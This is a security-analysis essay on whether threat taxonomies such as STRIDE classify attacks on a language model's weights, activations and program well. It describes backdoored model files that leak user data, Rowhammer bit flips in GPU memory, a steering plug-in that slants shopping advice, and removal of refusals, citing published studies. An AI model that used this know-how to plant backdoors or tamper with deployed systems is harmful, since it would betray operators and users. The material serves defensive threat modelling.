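# Do existing security threat taxonomies fit attacks on a model's internal computations?

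## How a model computes, and what a threat taxonomy is for

A threat taxonomy sorts possible attacks on a computer system into categories, so that defenders miss none of them and have a response ready for each. Two of the best known for ordinary software are STRIDE, a six-category checklist from Microsoft, and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Taxonomies for machine learning include MITRE's ATLAS and the one in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

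The familiar attacks on a language model use its prompts or training data. Less familiar attacks directly change the numbers inside the model, either the weights, which it learned in training, or the activations, which it computes each time it runs. Threat categories designed for software, or for prompts and training data, may not fit these direct attacks well.

The matter now has practical importance because of how people distribute and run models. Developers share them as files, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists several ways for an altered file to reach a victim: a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account, or interception between a download mirror and the user. Companies also extend models with third-party components, and Cisco, whose staff co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, has pointed out that any of these can bring security problems into the whole system.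 Many companies then run the extended models on hardware they share with strangers. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an attacker who wants to induce hardware faults needs physical access to the victim's machine or a foothold on the same platform, and shared hardware can provide that foothold.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers. The program is fairly short and much the same from one model to the next. The numbers are the weights, and they hold what the model learned. At run time the program takes an input, which is text cut into word fragments (tokens), and combines it with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding. Every intermediate value along the way is an activation. In symbols:

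h = f(θ, x)

where f is the program, θ (theta) the weights, x the input and h an activation.

The program works in stages called layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer. *SLIM* (2026) describes each transformer layer as having two parts: a self-attention mechanism, through which each token uses information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's values further. Each layer has its own weights and takes the previous layer's activations as input, so h₁ = f₁(θ₁, x), h₂ = f₂(θ₂, h₁), and so on. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

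A toy example shows why the notation is useful. A layer with one output, weights of 2 and −1, and inputs of 3 and 4 has an activation of 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. Suppose an attacker wants the next layer to receive 10 instead. The attacker can change the first input from 3 to 7, change the second weight from −1 to 1, or leave the inputs and weights alone and add 8 to the result before it reaches the next layer. The next layer receives 10 in all three cases, so its input alone can't be used to identify which change the attacker made.

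If the next input is 1 and 1, the original layer produces 1, and so does a layer whose result someone altered only once. The layer with the changed weight produces 3, and it keeps making errors until someone restores the weight. Real layers have thousands of outputs and add a non-linear step, but an attacker can still interfere with x, θ or h separately.

In practice, the same program, weights and input often give different values of h, contrary to what the equation suggests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes language models giving different results for identical prompts even after users turn off random sampling. In a passage from it that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is that server load varies, which changes how many requests the server processes together. Computers round as they add, so grouping the same numbers differently can change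 the last digits of the result. Strictly, f must therefore include the numerical conditions of the run. A defender who recomputes an activation to check whether anyone has altered it must either reproduce those conditions or allow a tolerance, and a small enough alteration could go undetected within that tolerance.

### Where the numbers sit

The weights begin as a file on disk. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is about 140 gigabytes, and Kyi calculates in *Framing LLM Inference* that reading it from a fast drive takes about 20 seconds. Because this is slow, serving software normally copies the weights into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) once, at startup, and keeps them there for the whole session. The model then uses only the copy in memory. A later change to the file has no effect until the next restart, and a change to the copy in memory does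 not show up in the file.

The loaded copy may be spread across several kinds of memory. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on detecting bit flips (changes of a single stored bit from 0 to 1 or back), lists memory chips beside the processor as well as memory and caches on the processor. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) calculates that, for typical workloads, a GPU running a model of this size reads all 140 gigabytes of weights and less than 1.4 gigabytes of activations and cached values to produce each token.

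Most activations last a fraction of a second. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn calculates a theoretical time of about 13 milliseconds for a model of roughly 70 billion weights to advance 64 conversations by one token each, and a typical activation is gone before then. It is needed only until the next operations have read it. In *Mosaic*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how software determines when each block of values is last used and then reuses its memory for another block. An activation therefore tends to leave no trace for an investigator to examine unless someone set out to record it.

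Some activations are kept longer because self-attention reuses them. To process a new token, it needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The program stores these in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with every token, and a server working on many requests at once holds a separate cache for each in GPU memory (*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, 2026).

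The cache can also outlive the request. If a later request opens with the same text, the server can reuse the stored values instead of computing them again, and when GPU memory runs short, some systems move them to the host computer's main memory and bring them back on demand, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains. Commercial services now sell this reuse as a feature. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes, renewed at each use, or one hour. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models and up to 24 hours on some older ones, and may keep the values, encrypted, in storage attached to the GPU. An activation kept this way is close to a stored file. According to OpenAI's documentation, the cache holds the computed values and not the tokens. Filtering the prompt therefore cannot show whether the stored values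 still match it.

How far a change spreads depends on which of these places it hits. *FlashAccel* (2026) notes, in discussing memory planning, that all requests share the weights but each has its own cache. A changed weight can therefore affect every user of the server. A changed activation affects one forward pass and whatever the model later writes because of it. A changed cache entry falls between the two, since it affects every later request that reuses it. Providers limit that reuse. For example, Azure doesn't share caches between subscriptions, according to Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation.

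### Threat models, threat taxonomies and risk scores

These terms refer to things with different purposes, but people use them loosely. Even NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment.

A threat model describes one system and the attackers its defenders have chosen to consider, including what those attackers can reach, know and want. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, the attacker can read and rewrite the whole weight file but cannot observe the victim's queries, the model's outputs or its internal values while it runs. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft that NIST has not finalised, recommend modelling threats to selected data instead of a whole system. That approach suits attacks on a model's internal computations because weights and activations are both data, with different locations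 and lifetimes.

A threat taxonomy classifies threats in general, while a threat model covers the threats to a particular system. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) adopts a definition of a taxonomy as a scheme that partitions a field of knowledge and defines how the parts relate. An analyst building a threat model checks whether each category in the taxonomy applies to the system, so they may never consider an attack that has no category.

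A risk score is a number or grade for how much a threat matters to a particular organisation. NIST's *risk* entry collects dozens of definitions, and most make risk a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. If a company puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 a year and the loss at $10 million, a simple score is the product, $100,000 a year. A severity score is narrower. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw can pose little risk to an organisation that does not run the affected software.

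### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most of these schemes are based on three properties that security is supposed to protect. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* takes them from US law. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means that people can access and use the information or system when they need to. Stealing a weight file compromises confidentiality, editing the file without authorisation compromises integrity, and making the model too slow to use compromises availability.

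Attacks on weights and activations are primarily attacks on integrity, but whether the word covers both depends on the definition. One version in NIST's *data integrity* entry covers data "in storage, during processing, and while in transit", which includes the weight file, the loaded copy and the activations. Another version requires only that nobody has altered the data since they were created, transmitted or stored. This fits weights and cached activations, but it fits less well when someone has tampered with the program so that it computes a wrong activation, because nobody altered that value after its creation. An older military definition, also listed in NIST's *integrity* entry, requires that data still match their source documents. The developer's original is something like a source document for a weight file, but an activation has none, so the only way to know what it should have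 been is to compute it again.

The three properties alone are too coarse to serve as a taxonomy. Howard and Longstaff made this objection in 1998 to schemes that sort attacks by result, arguing that nearly every attack fits a category but the analyst learns little from knowing which one. Sorting by result also puts attacks that work the same way into different categories. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes bit flips in the weights that interfere with when a model stops writing. The attacker has breached integrity, and the user notices that the service does not finish its answer.

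### Three tests of a taxonomy

Howard and Longstaff list six marks of a satisfactory taxonomy: its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They add that any real taxonomy will fall short on some of them. For judging how a framework handles a particular attack, the list comes down to three tests:

1. Every attack has a place.
2. Two analysts choose the same place.
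3. The place points to the right defence.

The first is the demand for exhaustive categories, which a category labeled "other" does not meet. Howard and Longstaff criticized an earlier scheme for relying on several such categories. Even a large taxonomy can be incomplete. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts 2,521 groups of attacks on language models but deliberately excludes weight manipulation because it requires a different threat model. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks through the input, but a security team that treated the catalogue as complete would overlook weight manipulation.

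The second test is whether the categories are exclusive, unambiguous and repeatable. Published papers differ on where changes to weights belong. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* counts weight manipulation among training-phase attacks, whereas *BARE-AI* concerns bit flips in the weights of models already in service. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses three phases, but it describes inference-time attacks as crafted queries and deployment-time attacks as aimed at updates, configurations and integration points. An analyst could defend classifying a bit flip in a running model under "training" because the target is what training produced, "inference" because of when it happened, or "deployment" because the model is in service, so the categories are ambiguous for this attack.

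The third is stricter than Howard and Longstaff's "useful", which meant giving insight into the field. It is closer to the standard in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), that a taxonomy should help designers anticipate and detect flaws. Security teams use categories to choose defences, so a category that lumps together attacks with different remedies will mislead them. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) separates tampering with a weight file before loading from tampering with the copy in memory afterwards, because the second gets past any check made at load time and needs a defence that works while the model runs. A single category for "modified weights" would hide that difference. Taxonomies also have purposes that don't require them to prescribe anything. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy,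 says on Cisco's blog that they exist above all to organise understanding, and that they also improve communication.

One attack sometimes calls for two defences. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, the route an attack takes determines which defences can detect it, and the resource it exhausts determines which controls can contain it. For example, a bit flip that keeps a model from ending its answer gets past every input filter, because nothing is wrong with the input, but a token limit enforced outside the model still cuts the answer off.

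## What counts as an attack on internal computation

Every prompt changes a model's activations. A question about football produces different values from a question about the weather, and so does a web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it. If an attack on internal computation were any attack that changes activations, every attack on a language model would qualify, and an analyst would learn nothing from the label.

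A more useful definition asks whether the computation departed from its design. The operator of a model has approved a program f and weights θ, and for any input x these determine the activation h = f(θ, x), apart from small rounding differences. An attacker can interfere in four ways:

1. In an input attack, the attacker changes only x. The model correctly computes f(θ, x′) from a bad input.
2. In weight tampering, the attacker changes θ, and the program correctly computes f(θ′, x) from bad weights.
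3. In program tampering, the attacker changes f, so the right input and weights go through the wrong operations.
4. In activation tampering, the attacker leaves x, θ and f alone and changes a result, so h no longer equals f(θ, x).

Tampering with a model's weights, program or activations is an attack on its internal computation. An input attack does not count as one, even if it produces unusual activations, because the model still processes the input as designed.

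Activations change in all of these attacks, so an investigator has to look for the earliest departure from the approved computation. Suppose someone adds a number to an activation in layer 10. Every later layer correctly processes the wrong values it receives, so its activations are wrong too, but the tampering happened only in layer 10. An attacker who edits one weight also makes many activations wrong without changing any of them directly. The investigator can compare the program and weights with approved copies, then recompute the activations from the recorded input. If the program and weights match but the recomputed activations differ from the originals, either someone tampered with an activation or the hardware made a mistake. The definition can be used to locate the departure, but not to determine whether anyone intended it.

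### Finding a wrong activation

Recomputation can work, at least in a controlled setting. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied vLLM, an open-source serving program that reuses the KV cache between requests. They turned off random sampling and ran 60 trials without flipping any bits, with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Every output matched its baseline token for token, so they could attribute any later difference to the bits they flipped. However, they compared only outputs and held the number of simultaneous requests fixed within each trial. A busy commercial server may be less repeatable.

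They then flipped single bits in the cached values of an 8-billion-parameter model, in 2,400 trials. Each value has 16 bits. At 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of flips turned the output into nonsense, and flips usually produced fluent text that differed from the original for at least some requests. Output changed only for requests that reused the damaged part of the cache, and the effect had not faded after 100 further requests.

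This is pure activation tampering, because the weights, program and input did not change. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) went further and used a single flipped bit in the cache to produce an output the attacker chose, with a success rate near 100% on five open models. Their attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights or training data. In both studies the researchers flipped the bits in software to imitate a hardware fault, and Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a real fault hitting a chosen part of the cache.

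They also propose defending against this by computing a checksum for each shared block and verifying it before the server reuses the block. This gives a cached activation something like the reference copy that a weight file has. The checksum can only reveal changes made after the server computed it, so it would not catch a value that was already wrong.

The definition must also cover random numbers. Language models usually choose the next token partly at random, and diffusion models, which generate images, start from random noise. It is more useful to treat these numbers as conditions of the run, like the way a server groups requests, than as input, and to treat the generator that draws them as part of f. Tampering with the generator is then program tampering. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes such an attack on a diffusion model's random-number generator, which leaves the weights bit-for-bit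 identical to the official release. If random numbers counted as input, this would be an input attack, and a defender would search the users' prompts for something that isn't there.

### A worked example

A simple example is a content filter with a single layer. Each message arrives as two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and the layer multiplies each by its own weight to produce h = (h₁, h₂). Both weights are 1, so h equals x. The filter passes the message if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive and flags it if the score is negative.

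The message (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the filter flags it. An attacker who wants it to pass can make h equal (3, 2) in several ways. One of them uses a bias, a stored number that a layer adds to its result. Biases count as weights because the model learns them in training. The last column of the table shows what happens when the message (2, 5) arrives afterwards.

| What the attacker does | Term changed | Score for (1, 2) | Score for (2, 5) |
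|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −1 (flag) | −3 (flag) |
| Changes the first message to (3, 2) | x | +1 (pass) | −3 (flag) |
| Raises the first weight from 1 to 3 | θ | +1 (pass) | +1 (pass) |
| Adds (2, 0) to h on every run | h | +1 (pass) | −1 (flag) |
| Stores (2, 0) as a bias | θ | +1 (pass) | −1 (flag) |

The change to the first message does not affect the second. The edited weight multiplies every input, so the second message scores 3×2 − 5 = +1 and passes. The added vector always contributes 2, so the second message scores (2 + 2) − 5 = −1 and the filter still flags it.

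The added vector and the stored bias give the same scores for any message. If the layer has weights W, input x and bias b, adding the vector v gives Wx + b + v, whether v is stored in b or added separately. No one could therefore tell the two apart by sending in messages and looking at the scores, yet changing the bias counts as weight tampering and adding the vector counts as activation tampering.

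The definition separates a bias stored in the weight file from a vector added at run time, even when both have the same effect on the filter. This distinction doesn't help someone who only wants to know how the filter behaves, but it helps a defender find the change and undo it. A bias in the weight file is present in every copy and survives a restart, and comparing the file with the original will expose it. A vector added at run time leaves the file intact, so the defender has to inspect the serving software and whatever plugs into it.

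The equivalence also holds beyond toy filters. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) turned a steering vector into a stored weight change, producing a backdoor that an attacker could distribute in an ordinary model file (*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*).

The example is misleading in one respect, because its attacker could reach h = (3, 2) by sending a different message. Prompts for a real language model consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they produce only isolated points in the continuous space of activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. The proof covers random vectors and vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average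 on another. Someone could construct a vector that matches a prompt's activation exactly at one token, but the two computations would almost surely diverge at the next token. Searches in three widely used open-weight models also found no matching prompts.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers and concerns only exact matches, so a prompt could still produce the same answer through different activations. It does mean that input attacks and activation tampering put a real model into different internal states, even when a reader can't tell them apart from the output. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful steering attack is not evidence that someone with access only to the prompt could do the same.

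Five cases, labelled A to E, show how the definition copes with published attacks.

### Case A: a poisoned weight file

An attacker posing as a model provider publishes a model with a backdoor, and a developer downloads it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies this route for AI agents, which use tools and browse the web on a user's behalf. The attacker doesn't need to know about the developer's data or training schedule. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, and the researchers test whether the backdoor survives. If it does, the agent works normally until it reads something containing a trigger, then sends confidential information to the attacker's server.

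Boisvert and colleagues found this route effective, along with two others in which the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data or the websites a developer collects it from. Their experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, one for tool use and one for web navigation. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to create a backdoor that leaked user information with over 80% success. That figure covers the study's backdoors in general and does not measure how often they survive clean fine-tuning.

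The term that changes is θ, but it can be hard to say what it changed from. If someone alters a well-known model and uploads the result, anyone can compare it with the clean original. But if an attacker trains a model from scratch and publishes it under their own name, there is no clean original, and the victim's copy matches the publisher's exactly. The definition covers this case only if "approved weights" means the weights the developer believed they were getting, which is a description ("a capable model with no hidden behaviour") rather than a list of numbers.

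Fine-tuning makes the comparison even harder. It legitimately changes the weights, so the deployed model differs from the download whether or not the download was poisoned. Any unauthorised change is mixed with the authorised changes in the same weights.

A poisoned model download can leave the weights untouched. Model files often include a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can put a backdoor there. The file arrives by the same route and from the same kind of publisher as one with poisoned weights, but the attacker has changed f, and a defender who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong. "Poisoned model file" describes how an attack arrives, so the analyst has to open the file to find out which term the attack changes.

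### Case B: bit flips in GPU memory

Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000.

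The researchers assume an attacker who is another customer, takes turns with the victim on the same GPU and has no special privileges. The card's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, is off. They found eight flips across the four sections of memory they tested, and none on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips reduced the most accurate classifier from about 80% accuracy to under 0.1%, and the other classifiers did no better. The remaining two flips made almost no difference.

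The reason is that each weight was stored as a 16-bit number, in which some bits set the scale and others the fine detail. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. Flipping a detail bit changes the weight only slightly. The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. However, for one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough on average.

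GPUHammer is clearly weight tampering, though it changes the copy of the weights in memory rather than the file. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an earlier attack of this kind, which used software to alter the parameters of running models without making persistent changes to the system.

Two papers from 2026 make the case more serious and harder to classify. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. This let an ordinary user read and write all of the GPU's memory and then take full control of the host computer. ECC was again off, as it was by default at two cloud providers the researchers checked.

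One of their demonstrations was program tampering. It left the weights alone and changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic that models depend on. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and running time changed by less than 7%. The damage was about the same as in GPUHammer, but restoring the weights from a clean file would not have repaired it. The altered library also affected every model tested, whereas a bit flip in a weight affects only one model.

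The definition does not cover the page-table flips, because the model's input, weights, program and activations all stay correct until the attacker uses the new access. It classifies what someone does to the computation and has no category for how they gained access. An analyst needs to record both, since the same access also let Lin and colleagues copy a language model's weights, which breaches confidentiality without changing the computation.

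*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then undermined the main defence. On four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with ECC off, its attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, 500 to 23,500 times as many as earlier attacks. On the A6000, the card GPUHammer used, the rate rose from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000.

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC, which NVIDIA had recommended as the primary protection. On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the GPU until it was reset. In one case, three bits flipped together, and ECC made the data worse without reporting an error. The researchers also took control of the host computer with ECC on, in a single-tenant setting.

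The evidence still concerns a narrow range of hardware. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type in server chips such as the A100 and H100, or on those with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. The published accuracy losses are for image classifiers, not language models. These papers therefore don't show that anyone renting time on a large AI company's servers could corrupt its models. But the technique advanced far in little more than a year, so the next attack may not have the same limits.

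Case B is awkward to classify because a single technique can change different terms. A bit flip in a weight changes θ, a flip in library code changes f, and a flip in the KV cache changes h. The label "Rowhammer" names the method and points towards hardware defences, but it doesn't identify what the attacker damaged or what the operator has to restore.

### Case C: a steering plug-in that alters recommendations

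Developers now share steering vectors as plug-ins that adjust a model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) considers an attacker who publishes such a plug-in on a public platform. The plug-in works as described, but when a user asks for advice on what to buy, it also pushes the model towards one brand and away from its competitors. The attacker needs only public models and consumer hardware, and doesn't know in advance which model the user will run or what they will ask.

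The researchers audited eight open-source steering libraries and found the same three weaknesses across them. The libraries did not verify signatures or file hashes, they let a plug-in read and write activations in any layer, and they did not monitor its activity there. In tests on five language models, with six brands in three commercial domains, the attack's highest success rate was 97.8%, and the models kept refusing harmful requests. A defence that suppresses abnormal changes to activations at run time reduced the success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested.

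Yan and colleagues formally require the weights to stay the same (θ′ = θ). The input doesn't change either, so only the activations, h, can change, and the case looks like simple activation tampering.

The difficulty is that software has to add the vector on every forward pass, and one could argue that this software is now part of the program. In that case the attacker has changed f, and nobody has tampered with the activations, because they are exactly what the new program determines. This plug-in also contains a small trained component that controls when it intervenes. That component has its own parameters, so one could even argue that the attacker has added to θ.

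A workable rule is to let f mean only the model's own operations and θ only its own weights, excluding any plug-ins. Under this rule, the altered branch in cuBLAS is program tampering because one of the model's operations no longer runs correctly. The plug-in is activation tampering because every operation still runs correctly and something outside the model changes the result. The rule is a convention, and an analyst could choose a different one without getting any facts wrong. But it matches how each attack is repaired, since removing the plug-in restores the model, while the altered library has to be replaced.

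A user who installs a steering plug-in consents to some changes in activations but not others. They may have agreed to stronger refusals but not to slanted shopping advice, even though both come from the same file and use the same permission. Whether a change is unauthorised therefore depends on its effect. The reference value for h has to be the model's own result plus the steering the user agreed to, but a plug-in's written description is rarely precise enough to calculate that value.

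### Case D: text that wipes a model's memory

Mamba, a design that competes with the transformer, has no KV cache and instead keeps a running summary of fixed size called the recurrent state. At each token it multiplies the old state by one factor and adds new information scaled by another:

new state = a × old state + b × new information

The model computes a and b from the token it is reading, which lets it keep some information and discard the rest. Suppose the state holds the number 8 from an important passage. After six more tokens, about 7.5 of it remains if a = 0.99 at each step, but if a = 0.1, only 0.000008 remains and newer information has replaced it. A transformer could still attend to the original passage, but Mamba keeps only the state.

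*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that short pieces of text can produce this effect. In the simpler version of its threat model, the attacker can only write text that the model will read, like any chatbot user. In the stronger version, the attacker can also study the model's internals while composing the text.

In one experiment, models read abstracts of scientific papers followed by true-or-false questions, with a hostile phrase somewhere in between. Scores ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. Mamba scored 0.24 without an attack, and its score dropped by 62% on average across seven phrases. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed at or very near 1. The comparison is not quite fair, because SmolLM3 has had extra training in following instructions and this version of Mamba has not. Pythia,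 the transformer that matches Mamba in size and training data, scored close to zero even without an attack, so an attack could barely lower its score. Jamba, a much larger model that combines the Mamba and transformer designs, provides stronger evidence. It withstood the simple phrases, but its score collapsed under some of those written with knowledge of its internals.

Despite its name, "hidden state poisoning" (case D) is an input attack. The attacker supplies text, and the model updates its state using its own rule and weights, so the ruined state is exactly the f(θ, x) the design calls for. Running the same text through a clean copy of Mamba reproduces the ruined state, whereas recomputing a cache corrupted by flipped bits gives the correct values. Classifying attacks by where the damage appears would group the two together, because both leave wrong-looking values in the model's working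 memory.

Case D also differs from the usual prompt injection, in which inserted text gives the model a new task. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) point out in *CLASP* that hidden state poisoning needs no such task, because the forgetting is itself the harm. They built a detector and tested it on 2,483 résumés, some with hostile text inserted, as if a company were using a model to screen applicants. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% for identifying the affected résumés. The score averaged 91.6% against phrases unlike any in its training data.

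The detector runs the text through a Mamba model and looks for unusual activations. The attack changes only the input, but the evidence for it is inside a model. A team that took the label "input attack" to mean it only needed to filter words would overlook this defence. What an attack changes helps show what to repair, but it doesn't limit where defenders can look for the attack.

### Case E: an owner who removes a model's refusals

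The holder of an open-weight model can alter their own copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They might change either the weights (θ) or the activations (h).

Whether case E is weight tampering or activation tampering matters less than whether it fits the definition of either. Both are unauthorised changes to a design that an operator has approved. In case E, the operator makes the change. Nobody has broken into their computer or deceived them, and the model computes exactly what they want, so case E is not an attack when judged against the operator's design.

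Removing a model's refusals is an attack if the standard is the developer's design, because the developer trained the model to refuse and it no longer does. But a developer who releases the weights publicly has given up control over the copies, and the licence may have permitted modification. The people with the most reason to object are those whom someone might harm with the altered model's help, and they never approved any design.

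How case E is classified also depends on who holds the weights. Mishra and colleagues caution that defeating an open-weight model's safeguards by steering does not imply a corresponding risk for a closed model, whose users can only send it text. If an outsider made the same change to a company's private model, the company would be the victim and case E would become ordinary weight or activation tampering, even though the altered numbers could be identical.

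## How STRIDE and ATT&amp;CK classify changes to weights and activations

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 to help product developers, most of whom were not security specialists, think of threats to their own software. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property violated |
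|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denies an action, and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Reads something secret | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable or too slow | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Does something they have no permission to do | Authorisation |

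Under this table, any unauthorized change to a model's weights or activations is tampering. That is correct but not very informative, and in practice analysts often choose other categories, depending on how they diagram the system and which effect of the attack they have in mind.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft later turned the six categories into a procedure, STRIDE-per-element. The analyst draws the system as a data flow diagram and marks a trust boundary wherever data pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. The analyst then goes through the diagram one element at a time and considers only the threats that apply to that kind of element.

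| Element | Example in a model service | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| External entity (a person or outside system) | A user, or the model's publisher | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process (a running program) | The serving software | All six |
| Data store | The weight file | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | A prompt, an answer, a download | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

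In STRIDE, spoofing and elevation of privilege don't apply to data stores, because a file can't log in as someone else or hold permissions. Repudiation applies only if the store holds logs.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) diagrams a typical system of this kind, in which a company downloads model weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs them with the program llama. Shostack, who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, argues that such diagrams don't need extending to include language models.

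That holds for the weight file. In case A, the poisoned download, the analyst identifies the file as a data store and considers tampering. The usual remedy is to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the publisher lists. This would catch someone who altered the file between the publisher and the company. It would not catch the attacker in case A, who is the publisher, because the hashes match. The backdoor gets in even though the analyst chose the right category and its standard defence. If the attacker tampered with anything, it was during training, on a computer that is not in the company's diagram.

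Activations are harder to place because an ordinary diagram shows the running model as a single process, with no element for the activations, which exist only inside it. All six STRIDE threats, including tampering, apply to a process, but nothing prompts the analyst to consider the values passed between layers.

This depends on how the company runs the model. Large models often do not fit on one GPU, so operators put different layers on different GPUs or machines, and each machine sends its activations to the next. Some services also compute a prompt's KV cache on one machine and send it to another that generates the answer. In both cases the activations are a data flow, so the analyst has to consider tampering with them. If the service saves the cache for later requests, the cache is also a data store. Two companies could therefore run the same model and face the same attack, but only one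 would find it by following the procedure.

Analysts can get around this by expanding a process into a more detailed diagram. If each layer becomes a process, every activation passing between layers becomes a data flow. For a model with 80 layers, that adds 79 nearly identical arrows, each with the same three threats. Expanding only the places an outsider can reach is more useful.

This can work well, as in Case C, the steering plug-in that slants shopping advice. The analyst draws the plug-in as a separate process, with one arrow for the activations it reads and another for those it writes. Because a stranger wrote the plug-in, both arrows cross a trust boundary. The analyst then considers tampering for the arrow back into the model, and all six threats for the plug-in itself. Repudiation is relevant because Yan and colleagues found that none of the eight steering libraries they audited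 monitored what plug-ins did. If a customer complained about biased advice, the company would have no record to show whether the plug-in caused it.

In case B, bit flips in GPU memory, the attacker's program accesses only its own memory and never sends the model anything. A normal diagram would therefore show the two customers' programs as separate processes with no arrow between them. If the analyst drew the GPU's memory as a data store that both customers use, they would see the tampering threat immediately. But an analyst who didn't already know about Rowhammer would have little reason to draw it that way, since the hardware is supposed to keep the customers apart.

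### Weights as data and as program

STRIDE treats data stores and processes as different things, but a model's weights have features of both. They are stored in a file like data, but they also determine what the model does, much as instructions would. The security company Sophos writes that a trained network "blurs the boundaries between a database and a set of instructions". It compares this to the older confusion of code and data that let memory overflow attacks run an attacker's data as code.

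A weight edit can also count as elevation of privilege. In case A, the agent can read confidential information and contact websites. The attacker has no account on the company's systems and could not read that information directly. The backdoor lets the attacker make the agent read it and send it out, using permissions that nobody gave the attacker. Sending it out is also information disclosure. If the attacker posed as a reputable publisher to get the file accepted, the attack involves spoofing too.

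Whether elevation of privilege applies depends on what the company has connected to the model. If the same attacker put a backdoor in a content filter with no tools, they would get some wrong verdicts but no new permissions. The change to the weights could be the same size in both cases, so an analyst can't choose the category by examining the weights alone.

The choice of category matters because it affects which defences a team considers. Tampering suggests protecting the file with hashes, signatures and access controls, while elevation of privilege suggests limiting what the model can do, for example by blocking connections to unknown servers. Limiting the model is more useful in case A because it works even when the file was bad from the start, but a team that recorded only "tampering" might never consider it.

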